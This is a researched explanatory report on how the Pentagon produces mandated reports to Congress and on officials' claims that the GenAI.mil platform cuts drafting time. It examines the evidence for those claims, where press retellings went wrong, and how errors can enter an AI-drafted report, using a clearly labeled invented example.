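# The Pentagon's use of AI to write its reports to Congress

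## What the Pentagon must report to Congress, and how a report is made

In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that generative AI could draft in five hours a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. He was speaking at a Washington think tank and did not name the report (transcript in Hudson Institute, *Winning the Innovation Competition*, 2026).

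Congress requires a great many such reports. A mandated report is a report or briefing that a law or a congressional committee requires the Department of Defense to deliver. The subjects on one list, which the Department of Defense released under the Freedom of Information Act, run from a low-yield nuclear warhead to parking at the National Maritime Intelligence Center. (The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War. The statutes still have the old name, and for that reason the department kept it in the Department of Defense's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025*, itself a mandated report.)

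Generative AI is software that produces text or other content in response to instructions. Here it mostly means large language models, which learn from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Such a model can present a false or unsupported statement as fact, in the same fluent prose as a true one. This is usually called a hallucination. Committees draw on mandated reports for hearings and bills, so a hallucination in a report could end up in either.

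### Where the requirements come from, and what they are for

The two main sources of mandated reports are the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which is the yearly defense policy law, and the appropriations acts, which provide the money. The committees that write these bills also request further studies and briefings from the department in the reports that accompany the bills. According to the department, about 74 percent of the requirements for fiscal 2020 were associated with the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, which write the NDAA. That figure appears in *Defense Management* (2022), a study of the whole reporting process by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

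A reporting requirement has the force of law if it is in a statute, but not if it is in a committee report. Agencies may comply with committee report requirements anyway to stay on good terms with the committees that oversee them, according to *How Are Reporting Requirements Submitted to Congress?*, a paper by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's in-house research staff. The Pentagon's policy is to take "appropriate action" on both kinds, under a 2008 instruction titled *DoD Policy for Congressional Authorization and Appropriations Reporting Requirements*, which also sets out who does what.

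Congress gets much of its information about the executive branch from the executive branch itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) divides reporting requirements roughly into notifications of a decision, descriptions of what an agency has done or spent, plans, and studies of a problem. Notification is often a condition of using a power. For instance, the NDAA for fiscal 2019 let the Secretary of the Navy waive a limit that applied to ships on forward deployment overseas, but only if the Secretary notified the defense committees in writing and gave reasons. Requiring a plan can force an agency to attend to something it would rather ignore. Studies may inform new legislation.

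The reports range from yearly accounts to one-off studies. The Agency Financial Report is a yearly account of the department's money. The House Armed Services Committee once asked for a report on likely American casualties in a war with North Korea. In the NDAA for fiscal 2021, Congress ordered a one-off study of toxic exposure at Karshi-Khanabad, an air base in Uzbekistan that American forces used after 2001. The department signed it in June 2025, according to *Signed in 2025*, a list from the Military Health System, the department's medical arm. The same list includes a yearly report on an autism care program, which it traces to a Senate committee report for fiscal 2016. The Military Health System's *Reports to Congress* includes another edition from April 2026.

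These reports require very different work. The writer of the autism report can start with last year's edition and update the figures, but for the Karshi-Khanabad report, someone first had to establish what the troops there had been exposed to.

It is hard to say how closely Congress reads the reports it gets. Elizabeth Field, the GAO director responsible for the 2022 study, told Federal News Network that many committee staff "really rely on" some of them. The Department of Defense seems wary of the question. Its guidance for offices that want a requirement repealed, *Proposals to Repeal, Modify or Consolidate Existing Reporting Requirements*, advises them to base their argument on efficiency or manpower, not on whether Congress reads the report.

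### From requirement to delivery

The office of the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Legislative Affairs (Legislative Affairs) identifies mandated reports, assigns them and oversees their delivery. When GAO reviewed the process, one person first went through the defense bills by hand, Field told Federal News Network. Officials then typed each requirement into CHARRTS, a tracking system more than 20 years old, as a "card" with the legal citation and the due date. Meanwhile, the department's components (the military services, the Joint Staff, and the many agencies and offices) searched the same bills for requirements they were likely to be assigned, and sent Legislative Affairs a list of those they accepted.

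Legislative Affairs next assigns each requirement to a component. A component that thinks the requirement belongs elsewhere can object, giving its reasons and saying who should have it instead, and Legislative Affairs decides. If Legislative Affairs reassigns the requirement, one of the two components must write an interim report under the 2008 instruction, so that the committee gets something by its deadline. The component that ends up with the requirement passes it to an "office of primary responsibility", whose staff gather the material and write the report.

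Michael's claim concerns the writing stage, but GAO studied how requirements and finished reports move through the department and gave the writing only part of a sentence. Since 2011, every report has had to show its estimated cost on the cover, which the component calculates with a standard tool. The estimate leaves out the cost of identifying, assigning, tracking and delivering the report, and of the department-wide review before delivery. The officials in charge of the tool told GAO that its accuracy depends heavily on what the component enters. The estimate therefore covers, very roughly, the part of the work that a language model might speed up, and the department has no matching figure for the rest.

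The draft then goes round the department for review and signatures. A report that falls under the department's rules on releasing information also needs clearance from its Office of Security Review before it can go to Congress. One that discusses pending legislation, or recommends any, also needs clearance from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. The Department of Defense instruction sets no time limit for either check, and GAO did not measure how long they take. The closest evidence comes from a different kind of review, the department's comments on GAO's draft reports. The department usually has 30 days to comment before publication, but GAO (2025) found that its timeliness had worsened significantly between December 2022 and November 2024, and that some GAO reports reached Congress late as a result. Many of the same pressures on senior staff presumably apply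 to both kinds of review.

Once the report is signed, the component delivers it with a transmittal letter, either directly or through Legislative Affairs, uploads a copy to CHARRTS and asks Legislative Affairs to close the requirement. The department had understood the law on electronic copies to make paper the default, and electronic delivery overtook paper only with the move to telework in the pandemic. Agencies must now also send their mandated reports to the Government Publishing Office (GPO), according to *Congressionally Mandated Reports*, the GovInfo page for GPO's public collection. This duty comes from the NDAA for fiscal 2023 and covers only reports that a statute requires (GPO 2024), so it excludes those that only a committee requested.

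### GAO's six challenges

For the 2022 study, GAO interviewed officials from 11 components that together had more than 80 percent of the department's reporting requirements in fiscal 2020. It identified six challenges and judged how far the department's reform plans would address each.

| Challenge | What GAO found | Would the plans address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow identification and assignment | Legislative Affairs could take three to six months. Seven of the 11 components said they could do their own, narrower search in days or weeks | Yes |
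| Wrong assignments, and poor records of the disputes | Three components typically contested 10–20, 10–25 and 25–50 percent of what they received; a fourth thought that more than 90 percent of assignments were right | Partly |
| Separate tracking systems | Staff copied entries by hand from CHARRTS into their own systems, and five components kept a spreadsheet as well | Partly |
| Delivery on paper | Paper took more time and money, and committee staff had trouble finding old reports | Yes |
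| Slow closing of finished requirements | CHARRTS could show a report as late when Congress already had it | Yes |
| Little performance data | The department did not regularly collect data on the time the process took or on whether reports were punctual | No |

Slow writing is not one of the six, but that is partly because of what GAO set out to examine, so it doesn't show that the writing is quick. The delays GAO did find are large. Field said in the Federal News Network interview that some reports are due within a year of a law's enactment. A six-month search for the right office would use up half of that time before the office was officially given the job. The components run their own early searches to reduce this delay, but that means the work is done twice.

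To speed up the search, the department was adapting CHARRTS to import spreadsheets of requirements that the Armed Services Committees had begun giving Legislative Affairs. The spreadsheets already listed the deadline and the responsible component for each requirement.

### What the counts are counts of

The usual figures for the burden come from GAO's study, which cites the department's own data showing 513 new reporting requirements in fiscal 2000 and 1,429 in fiscal 2020. The press tends to describe these requirements as reports. Rogelberg's Fortune article, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (2026), gives the rounded figures as the number of mandated reports. The Federal News Network host referred to 1,429 "annual reports", and Field did not correct the phrase.

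GAO defines a reporting requirement, in a footnote to the study, as a requirement for an unclassified report or briefing that comes from Title 10 of the U.S. Code (the permanent law on the armed forces), an NDAA, a defense appropriations act, or the committee and conference documents that accompany those acts.

The figure also counts requirements that were new that year, not reports sent. Some requirements call for a single report, perhaps a year or more later. A recurring requirement, like the one for the autism report, counts as new only once but produces a report every year. About two-thirds of the department's active requirements were contingent, meaning that they produce nothing until another event or report triggers them. GAO does not give the number of documents that actually went to Congress in fiscal 2020, which could have been well above or well below 1,429.

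The list that the Department of Defense released for 2019 and 2020 includes briefings, plans, notices, certifications and budget forms as well as reports, although it may not be the data behind GAO's count. A report on critical gaps in military physician specialties appears four times, and modernization of the M240 machine gun appears once as a study and once as a briefing. A notice or a budget form is unlikely to take 200 hours, so multiplying Michael's saving of 195 hours by 1,429 would overstate the department's gain.

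No later count for the whole department appears to be public, and there is no complete inventory for the government as a whole. The Congressional Research Service found more than 3,000 reporting requirements for all agencies in the statutes of a single Congress, 2017 to 2018, and warned that its keyword search had probably missed some.

### Late reports, and what became of GAO's advice

There is no reliable figure for lateness either. Legislative Affairs told GAO that it did not track timeliness consistently and that interest in the subject varied with the leadership. Contingent requirements have no fixed due date. More than four years passed between the Karshi-Khanabad requirement and the signed study, but that alone is little evidence that the study was late, because the Military Health System's list has no due dates.

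At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in November 2025, senators of both parties criticized the Pentagon for not briefing them. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Republican lawmakers lash out at Pentagon for keeping them in the dark* (2025) adds that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to get permission before dealing with members of Congress. In May 2026 Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, said that officials "refuse even to follow the law" on reporting deadlines. Reed is an opponent of the administration, and the quotation is second-hand, from a Roll Call reporter cited in Raw Story's *Dem blasts Pentagon during Hegseth hearing*. GAO provides firmer evidence. It found that of 28 defense organizations marked for workforce cuts in the fiscal 2026 budget request, at least three did not give Congress the explanation it had required (Defense One, 2026). Faster drafting would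 help when a report is late because nobody has had time to write it, but not when officials have decided not to send it or it is waiting for permission.

In 2022, GAO recommended that Legislative Affairs consult the components about its reforms, because officials from 10 of the 11 had not known how far those reforms went. It also recommended that Legislative Affairs set performance measures and goals for the process and collect the data to check them. The department agreed with both recommendations, but both are still open on GAO's public tracker. On the first, the Deputy Secretary of Defense issued a memorandum in December 2024 to clarify who assigns requirements. Legislative Affairs said in September 2025 that it was revising the department's instruction, but the revision had not come out by February 2026. On the second, officials cited updates that had made CHARRTS more efficient and easier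 to use, but GAO is still waiting for evidence of the measures, goals and data.

Field had explained in the Federal News Network interview why the second recommendation mattered. The department hoped its reforms would save time and money, but it had not said how much and had no way to know, because it did not track the total hours its people spent on mandated reports. The department therefore has no baseline for checking Michael's 200 hours.

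## What the officials said

Michael gave the figures of 200 hours and five hours in a single sentence on stage. Two months earlier, Jacob Glassman, another Pentagon official, had told an audience about a team that used AI to write a report to Congress and thought it was the team's best in five years. Neither man seems to have published any supporting evidence, so the claims rest on their word, and their exact wording matters a good deal.

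Michael is the Pentagon's Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and its chief technology officer, and Glassman is a deputy assistant secretary in Michael's directorate. Both were talking about GenAI.mil, an internal website that opened in December 2025 and gives the Pentagon's workforce access to commercial generative AI models. The department's AI office, which builds tools for the site, is also part of the directorate. Both men were therefore describing a product whose success reflects on them, though that doesn't make either story false.

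### Michael at the Hudson Institute

Michael spoke on June 12, 2026, in a public conversation with Dan Patt, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute. Michael said the previous administration had no real AI strategy, and Patt objected that he had printed out its strategy and read it. Michael answered that a strategy on paper was only an idea, and that his own consisted of projects. Patt then asked about GenAI.mil, one of those projects.

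Michael said few people in the department used AI before the launch, because they didn't know where to find it or what it was for. "The rules were unclear, so we just blew through that," he said. The department put Google's Gemini models on its unclassified networks, made case studies of what people did with them, and saw those uses spread. One example he gave was writing a job description. Another, toward what he called the "more exquisite" end, was someone saying, "I have to report to Congress every year on this thing." That person would load all the papers, ask the model to "draft me a congressional report that would otherwise take 200 hours" of staff time, and be done in five. Michael said all this was just catching up with what was basic in the commercial world.

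The Hudson Institute transcript is machine-made and only lightly edited, and it contains errors, such as labeling one of the day's panelists as an audience member. But DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), a news report from the same day, has the same sentence with the same figures, so there is little doubt about what Michael said.

What Michael meant is less clear, starting with who "I" is. The natural reading is that he was speaking as an imagined employee, to illustrate what someone in the department might do or say. An under secretary doesn't usually write a yearly report himself, and the sentence before was plainly in the voice of an employee delighted about job descriptions. DefenseScoop also prints the lines about Congress inside their own quotation marks, as more of that employee's speech. Michael may have had a real report in mind, perhaps from one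 of the case studies, but he didn't say so.

Michael didn't say where the figures came from either. Two hundred hours is five working weeks for one person, and cutting that to five hours saves 97.5 percent of the time. Both hour figures are round, and "would otherwise take" describes an estimate of the time needed without AI. Nothing in the sentence suggests that anyone timed the same report with and without AI. Another number in the same answer is a reason for some caution. He said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", but the Department of War (2026) reported in a June press release that 1.6 million had used GenAI.mil at any point in its first six months. Both can be right only if nearly everyone who ever tried the site went on to use it daily.

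The example is also favorable because it is a yearly report, like the one on autism care, and someone can "load all the papers" only if the papers exist.

Patt asked about the risks, saying that people were still worried about hallucinations. He also wondered how engaged employees would be "if they're just outsourcing it to the model". Michael replied that there were risks in everything. He said the department offered training, and 50,000 people had signed up for an hour-long session with Google, which had a waiting list. The department also had clear written policies, he said, and "appropriate guardrails" much like those in consumer products. He added that these were average employees, not "the warfighters in central command". He said AI was "not that different" from a web browser, which people can also use to search for things they shouldn't, so the department has policies against that.

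The comparison fits the risk that an employee will use the tool for something forbidden. Patt had asked about a different risk, that an employee can obey every policy, load the right papers, ask for a proper report, and still get a false figure in the draft. A browser shows whose page a claim comes from, while a model can write the claim straight into the employee's document. Michael didn't say how anyone would find such an error, or who would look for it. He also didn't address the point about engagement, which is relevant to such errors because a writer who has stopped paying attention is less likely to notice a wrong number.

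The safeguards he did name are hard to judge from his description. The 50,000 were about one in thirty of the users he claimed, and an hour is not long. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025), an official news story at the launch, also mentions online training and a reminder on the tool to double-check everything it provides. That reminder addresses Patt's question better than the browser does, although it leaves the checking to the user, who was trying to save time.

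As for the clear policies, Michael had said a few minutes earlier that the department "blew through" unclear rules. He may have meant that it cleared up the confusion, or that it didn't wait for the rules to be settled. The launch confused some people, though the policies could still have been clear by June. Employees who got a pop-up invitation wondered whether it was a cybersecurity test, according to Lopez, and Fortune (2026) reported in September that some service members and workers had not known about the initiative when it began.

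Sydney Freedberg of Breaking Defense had raised a sharper objection that morning, before Michael arrived. He told a panel of industry speakers that some people spend as much time correcting hallucinations and debugging AI-written code as they save. One panelist agreed that this happened, but said that companies that didn't adapt their working methods now would miss what the next models could do. When Freedberg later questioned Michael, he asked about the budget. Nobody asked Michael which report had taken five hours, and the other questions from the floor were about the war in Iran, the Defense Innovation Unit and whether concern for safety was holding the military back.

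In reply to the question about Iran, Michael said that the department was using AI for "human drudgery" and not for "the more exquisite things that require human judgment". He had earlier used "exquisite" to describe the report to Congress. He also applies the word to chips and weapons, so this is probably loose wording rather than a contradiction, but it is unclear whether he considers a mandated report drudgery. A single report may involve both drudgery, such as updating a table of figures, and judgment, such as deciding what to tell a committee about why a program failed.

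### Glassman at the Box Federal Summit

Glassman spoke on April 23, 2026, at the Box Federal Summit, a half-day event at a hotel near the Pentagon. Box sells software for storing and managing documents. According to the event page, FedScoop's *Content + AI Powering mission outcomes with secure AI insights* (2026), the summit would show agencies how to use AI to cope with shrinking budgets and "workforce constraints."

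The main account is a few paragraphs in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, an article on another subject. Glassman began with the staff lost through the Deferred Resignation Program, which kept federal employees on the payroll for some months if they agreed to leave. "We lost some really, really good people," he said, and the pressure on staff numbers would continue. The war with Iran had also added to the work.

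A report to Congress was due, and the team responsible for it had shrunk. Glassman said he was not going to tell Congress it would get no report, so he told the team to "use GenAI.mil, do the best you can". About a week later, the team told him they had generated the report and that "this is the best report we've written in the past five years". Glassman thought this was incredible. He didn't identify the report.

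Glassman's account is better evidence than Michael's remark in one respect, because he described an event he had taken part in. He gave the instruction and heard the reply. He also had little reason to invent such a story in front of colleagues who might know the team. It is reasonable to accept that by late April 2026 at least one team in the Pentagon had used generative AI to produce a report meant for Congress.

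The verdict on quality is weaker, because it was the team's opinion of its own work, passed on by Glassman. People who have written a report for years know the subject and remember the earlier editions, so they can judge whether a new one is better. But the team was reporting to a superior who had told them to use the tool, in a department that was pushing it hard, and they might have softened any criticism. "We're encouraging them to use it, they're pressurized to use it," Glassman said of the workforce. He told DefenseScoop separately that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything in GenAI.mil.

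"Best" is also ambiguous. A team used to assembling paragraphs from six offices might well be pleased with a language model's clear, even prose, which would read just as well if one of the figures were wrong. Glassman didn't say whether anyone had checked the report against its sources or systematically compared it with the older ones, and he mentioned no reader outside the team.

He also didn't say how much time the team saved. "About a week" is the time between his instruction and the reply. It doesn't show how many people worked on the report, for how many hours, or how long the previous edition took. It is consistent with Michael's five hours, since the team could have spent the rest of the week on other work, but also with 100 hours.

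Glassman was already enthusiastic about GenAI.mil. In January, a month after its launch, he called it "game-changing", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon’s Generative AI Push is ‘Game-Changing,’ Official Says* (2026). The article does not mention reports to Congress. In April he said that he had used the site daily for five months and could not recall ever regretting it.

He also said that there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for all the efficiency gains, and compared the problem to measuring what people gained when they moved from typewriters to PCs and Microsoft Word. His point is reasonable for the department as a whole, because a general-purpose tool saves a few minutes on each of thousands of tasks, and nobody logs those minutes. The time saved on a single report would be much easier to measure, because the team could write down its hours.

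### A draft or a finished report

Michael used the word "draft", and five hours can't plausibly cover the review, clearance and signatures that come after the writing. He most likely meant that an employee who already has the papers can produce a first draft from them in five hours.

It is less clear what the 200 hours cover. Michael said they were for "a congressional report", which could mean the whole job, including gathering material and making rounds of corrections. If so, he was comparing a finished report with a first draft. If, for illustration, 60 of the 200 hours went on checking and revising, and that work took just as long when a model wrote the draft, the new total would be 65 hours. That would be a saving of about two-thirds, compared with 97.5 percent. The saving would be smaller if the AI draft needed more checking than a human one, and larger if the model also helped with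 the checking.

Glassman's team said it had "generated" the report, which sounds closer to finished. But a week is short for a department-wide review, and Glassman didn't say that the report had been through one or that Congress had received it. Later readers may have corrected it heavily or hardly at all.

### How the press told the story

Jeremy Hsu covered the story for Ars Technica on June 16, and Rogelberg's Fortune article followed on June 19. Rogelberg put the two officials' remarks side by side, noted that Glassman had not identified his report, and wrote that it was not yet clear whether the work was any good. The Pentagon did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

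Several retellings went beyond what the two men said. TechRadar's *Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can* takes its title from a remark by Glassman but attributes it to Michael. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* adds items to Michael's list of everyday uses. It also places ChatGPT and Grok on the site in June, but Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that they did not join until August 31.

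| Article | What it printed | What the record has |
|---|---|---|
| TechRadar | Michael urged Pentagon staff to "use GenAI.mil, do the best you can" | Glassman said this, recalling an instruction to one team |
| TechRadar | Michael pointed to AI-generated reports that Congress had published | Michael mentioned no actual report, published or not |
| TechRadar | Michael concluded that only a handful of people read mandated reports | Michael did not say this at the Hudson Institute |
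| The Next Web | Michael described staff summarizing meeting notes and building budgets | His two examples were job descriptions and a report to Congress |
| The Next Web | Work that took 200 hours "can now be completed" in five | Michael spoke of having the model "draft" a report |
| Rogelberg | According to Michael, AI has cut the time to produce these reports "exponentially" | Michael gave one illustrative example |

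The first of these slips changes the meaning most. Glassman was telling a short-staffed team to deliver what it could. If the chief technology officer had said the same words to the whole workforce, they would have been something like a rather careless policy on reports to Congress.

The errors about Michael's figures are subtler. The articles presented his example as an established result and his draft as a completed report, so readers could reasonably have believed that the Pentagon had measured a forty-fold gain across its mandated reports.

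TechRadar also says that workers are expected to review AI-written content before they submit it. That may be the rule, but Michael didn't mention it, even when Patt's question gave him the opportunity. The Next Web noted that the Pentagon had disclosed no error rates or internal assessment of quality, but it considered the risk in drafting these reports relatively low because a human reviewer can catch a misquoted statistic. A reviewer with the sources and enough time can do that, but neither official said that one had done so.

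### Statements since June

Officials continued to praise the site through the summer. In a June press release, the Department of War said that personnel had cut "many tasks from months to days", but it did not list the tasks. On June 30 Cameron Stanley, the department's Chief Digital and AI Officer, discussed a different kind of paperwork, the documents needed to approve software for use on military networks. Approval can take two years. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*, Stanley expressed hope that generative AI "could actually do a lot of the compliance tasks".

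In September, officials' claims were about how many people used the site. A senior official provided the headline figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). That figure does not measure what those people produced.

As of December 2026, neither Michael nor Glassman appears to have identified his report by title or corrected his account, and the department doesn't seem to have done either. If Michael's example was a real yearly report, anyone with the title could compare the cost estimate on the cover of the AI-drafted edition with the one on the previous edition. Those estimates are rough, but a fall from 200 hours to five should be visible in them.

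## GenAI.mil and how a report is drafted with it

Michael and Glassman both credited GenAI.mil, but neither described how anyone uses it to write a report. The site's published features and the way language models work give a fair idea of the procedure and of how a wrong figure could reach a committee.

### The platform

GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025, with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a unit in Michael's directorate, led the launch, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). The platform opened 54 days after it was ordered, according to *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), an essay published by the think tank CNAS and written by Joshua Marcuse, a director at Google Public Sector, whose company supplies Gemini.

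Every service member, civilian employee and contractor could use GenAI.mil immediately. Hegseth told them in a memo that AI should be "in your battle rhythm every single day," as Arroyo reported in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (2025).

Before GenAI.mil, the Air Force Research Laboratory had built NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot, and the Army had one called CamoGPT. Some offices used Ask Sage, a commercial service that offers government customers a choice of models. James Mazol, Michael's deputy, later described the department's earlier tools as "homebrew, bespoke models" (Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). By early February, five of the six military branches had made GenAI.mil their preferred platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Navy ordered all its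 commands to switch by April 30, as CDO Magazine reported in *US Navy Mandates GenAI.mil for Enterprise CUI, IL5 AI Use* (2026).

The Department of War announced a partnership with OpenAI in February (*GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*), but ChatGPT Mil did not appear until August 31, together with a government version of Grok. The department had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude. Vincent reported that the plan fell through after Anthropic sought contract terms against using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on any lawful use.

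Gemini was the only commercial model on the site when both officials spoke, so Glassman's team almost certainly used it to write its report. The team finished before May 19, when Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to both the public and the Pentagon. A team doing the same job now would have newer models and more of them. One defense official preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for "text-based work", according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The Department of War describes ChatGPT Mil as suited to "document-heavy unclassified work", which fits most mandated reports.

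GenAI.mil runs on the department's unclassified network. Its tools are cleared for controlled unclassified information, which law or policy restricts even though it isn't classified. They meet Impact Level 5, the highest authorization for sensitive unclassified data. Staff can therefore load an internal spreadsheet of repair costs, but they can't use the site to draft a classified annex. Mazol said in September that the department would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks. At the same conference Stanley, the department's AI chief, worried about computing capacity. He wanted to match the size of the model to each use to reduce running costs, so the newest and largest model may not always draft a report.

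### From last year's files to this year's draft

Suppose that Congress requires a yearly report on fire trucks at military airfields: how many the services own, how many are out of service, and what the overdue repairs would cost. The report and all its figures are invented. Last year's edition gave 1,240 trucks, of which 186, or 15 percent, were out of service, and $38 million of overdue repairs. This year the services have sent new spreadsheets:

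| Service (invented figures) | Trucks | Out of service | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 310 | 62 | 20% |
| Navy | 420 | 63 | 15% |
| Air Force | 560 | 84 | 15% |
| Total | 1,290 | 209 | 16.2% |

A note in the Navy's file explains that its overseas stations had not replied by the cutoff date. Last year's count included them.

The writer begins by uploading last year's report, the three spreadsheets, the text of the requirement and any guidance on format. This is "drafting from supplied documents", as opposed to asking the model what it learned about fire trucks in training. Mistakes can enter before the model writes anything. A corrected Air Force spreadsheet may still be in a colleague's inbox, and nothing in the uploaded files will show that it exists. The writer may also upload last year's wording of the requirement when the latest NDAA has added a question, such as how long trucks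 wait for repair.

The site offers some help with finding the right rules. In June 2026 the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which runs GenAI.mil, moved a search tool covering more than 50,000 defense policy documents onto the site (CDAO, 2026). In May, Stanley had told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* that some of the site's custom assistants were "querying the U.S. Code to meet legislative requirements in record time" (Stanley, 2026). No other claim in that testimony comes closer to addressing mandated reports, and this one concerns looking up the law more than writing. The U.S. Code also omits any requirement that exists only in a committee report.

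Next the software has to get the files to the model, which can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If the files fit, the software can send all of them with the writer's instruction. For larger collections it can use retrieval-augmented generation, a feature of Gemini for Government. In the usual version, the software splits the files into passages and turns each passage, as well as the instruction, into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then sends the model only the passages whose numbers are most similar to the instruction's.

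Retrieval can miss relevant text. An instruction to "summarize how many trucks are out of service" will probably bring up the Navy's table, but it may not bring up the note about overseas stations, which mentions neither trucks nor repairs. The model then can't include the caveat. Giving the model the whole file avoids this, though it can still overlook one line in several hundred pages. A table can also lose its columns when software converts a PDF to plain text.

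Gemini for Government can also use Google Search, which is useful for checking the name of a law but could bring in an old truck count from a base's website. The department claimed at launch that retrieval and web search "dramatically" reduce the risk of hallucinations, but gave no figure. The claim is plausible for invented facts, because the model has real text to work from, but retrieval and search do much less to prevent errors that come from an outdated file.

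A careful writer would then ask for an outline rather than the whole report at once. An easy mistake here is to copy last year's headings, which leaves no place for the new question about repair times. An outline is short enough to compare with the statute line by line, so omissions are easiest to catch at this stage.

The model predicts the words of the draft from the supplied passages, what it has written so far and the patterns it learned in training. The finished prose doesn't show which of these a statement came from. If none of the services sent a new repair cost, the draft may repeat last year's $38 million as though it were current. It may also attribute the rise in broken trucks to a parts shortage that none of the files mention, because similar reports often mention shortages. If the draft leaves out the Navy's caveat, readers will assume the increase from 1,240 to 1,290 trucks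 is accurate, when the real increase is larger.

Models can also make mistakes in calculations. The correct share of trucks out of service is 209 out of 1,290, or 16.2 percent, but a model might average the three services' percentages and report 16.7. Some products have the model write and run a short program for arithmetic, which prevents addition errors but doesn't stop the model from choosing the wrong formula.

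Revising a draft can introduce errors. If the writer asks for a shorter summary, the model may rewrite sentences that were already right, for example by shortening "Navy trucks in the United States" to "Navy trucks". A writer who corrects 16.7 to 16.2 in the main text may leave the old figure in the summary, which is the part a busy committee aide is most likely to read. Comparing each version with the last would reveal such problems, but it would take some of the time the tool was meant to save.

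Citations help only if a reviewer opens them. If a draft cites a maintenance study that doesn't exist, a search of the uploaded files would quickly show that. A citation to a real file that doesn't support the sentence is harder to spot. For example, the draft might cite the Army's spreadsheet for the supposed shortage of parts, and a reviewer who recognizes the file name may not open it.

Human writers make most of these mistakes too, and anyone who has updated a yearly report from the previous edition has probably carried over an outdated number. But someone who receives a finished AI draft may never have opened the Navy's file, which they would have had to do to type in the figures themselves.

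A reviewer with only the draft can recalculate 16.2 percent from its table, but can't tell that the Navy note is missing or that the Air Force corrected its spreadsheet. Catching those errors requires someone who has the source files and knows what should be among them, usually the office that wrote the report. The writer's first check is therefore more important than any of the later signatures. A second model could help with that check, since the site now has three. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* says they offer "a first, second and third opinion". But three models working from the same incomplete files would all miss the same correction.

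### The department's written rules

Michael said the policies were "written out clearly". The public can check this only in part. A July 2024 memorandum sets department-wide guidelines for governing generative AI, but authorized staff have to request it in writing. The CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced a public toolkit to help offices apply the memorandum.

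The most detailed public rules are in the Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an instruction for the people who write the department's news releases and run its social media accounts. It does not apply to other work. The Army has its own rules on keeping records.

The instruction allows staff to put non-public information only into AI systems authorized for that kind of information, which rules out ordinary consumer chatbots. GenAI.mil is authorized for controlled unclassified information. When it opened, however, staff were also banned from uploading personal data, sources told DefenseScoop. That ban would not affect the fire truck report, but it could affect one based on patients' records.

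The duty to check is broader. eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers* reports that Hegseth directed all personnel to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". That covers a draft report to Congress, but it leaves open what counts as verifying. The public affairs instruction is more specific. It requires an office to decide in advance who will review the output. It also suggests that reviewers confirm that statements are correctly attributed and rest on authoritative sources, and that they check for outdated information, which would catch the $38 million figure.

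The same instruction in effect requires a document to disclose whether and how generative AI was used to prepare it. If AI created content central to a news release, the release must carry a notice that describes the use and confirms that staff reviewed the result. If AI only improved the wording, a notice is usually recommended but not required. The file's metadata must record the same information, and staff must be able to identify the AI-written parts if asked.

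The Army goes furthest on record keeping. The Department of the Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025) requires the owners of AI systems to capture prompts and outputs, decide which are official records, and keep those. These records can be released under the Freedom of Information Act. If the Army wrote the fire truck report, an outsider could in principle request the prompts and see whether the writer had asked the AI to check the sources. The memo covers only the Army, so it would not apply to Glassman's team in the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

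Under the public affairs instruction, personnel remain responsible for their use of AI. The instruction traces this rule to the AI ethics principles the department adopted in 2020. If Gemini gets a total wrong, the writer and the official who signs the report are still responsible for the error.

None of these public documents contains a rule specifically for reports to Congress. The 2024 memorandum may contain one, but outsiders can't easily find out. The department's 2008 instruction on mandated reports would be the obvious place for such a rule. If generative AI wrote both the fire truck report and a news release announcing it, the current public affairs instruction would require a notice on the release but not on the report.

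### What the user counts measure

Officials have mostly defended GenAI.mil with figures on its use. The figures come from different people and count different things.

| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | More than 1 million | "Unique users" | Department of War |
| April 23 | More than 1.2 million | "Discrete users" | DefenseScoop |
| June 12 | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day" | Hudson Institute |
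| June 23 | More than 1.6 million | Personnel who "have used" the site | CDAO |
| August 13 | 1.7 million | "Active users" | CNAS |
| September 22 | 1.7 million | Personnel who "have used" the site | Harper |
| September 22 | About 500,000 | People using it "pretty much every day" | Harper |
| September 24 | More than 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

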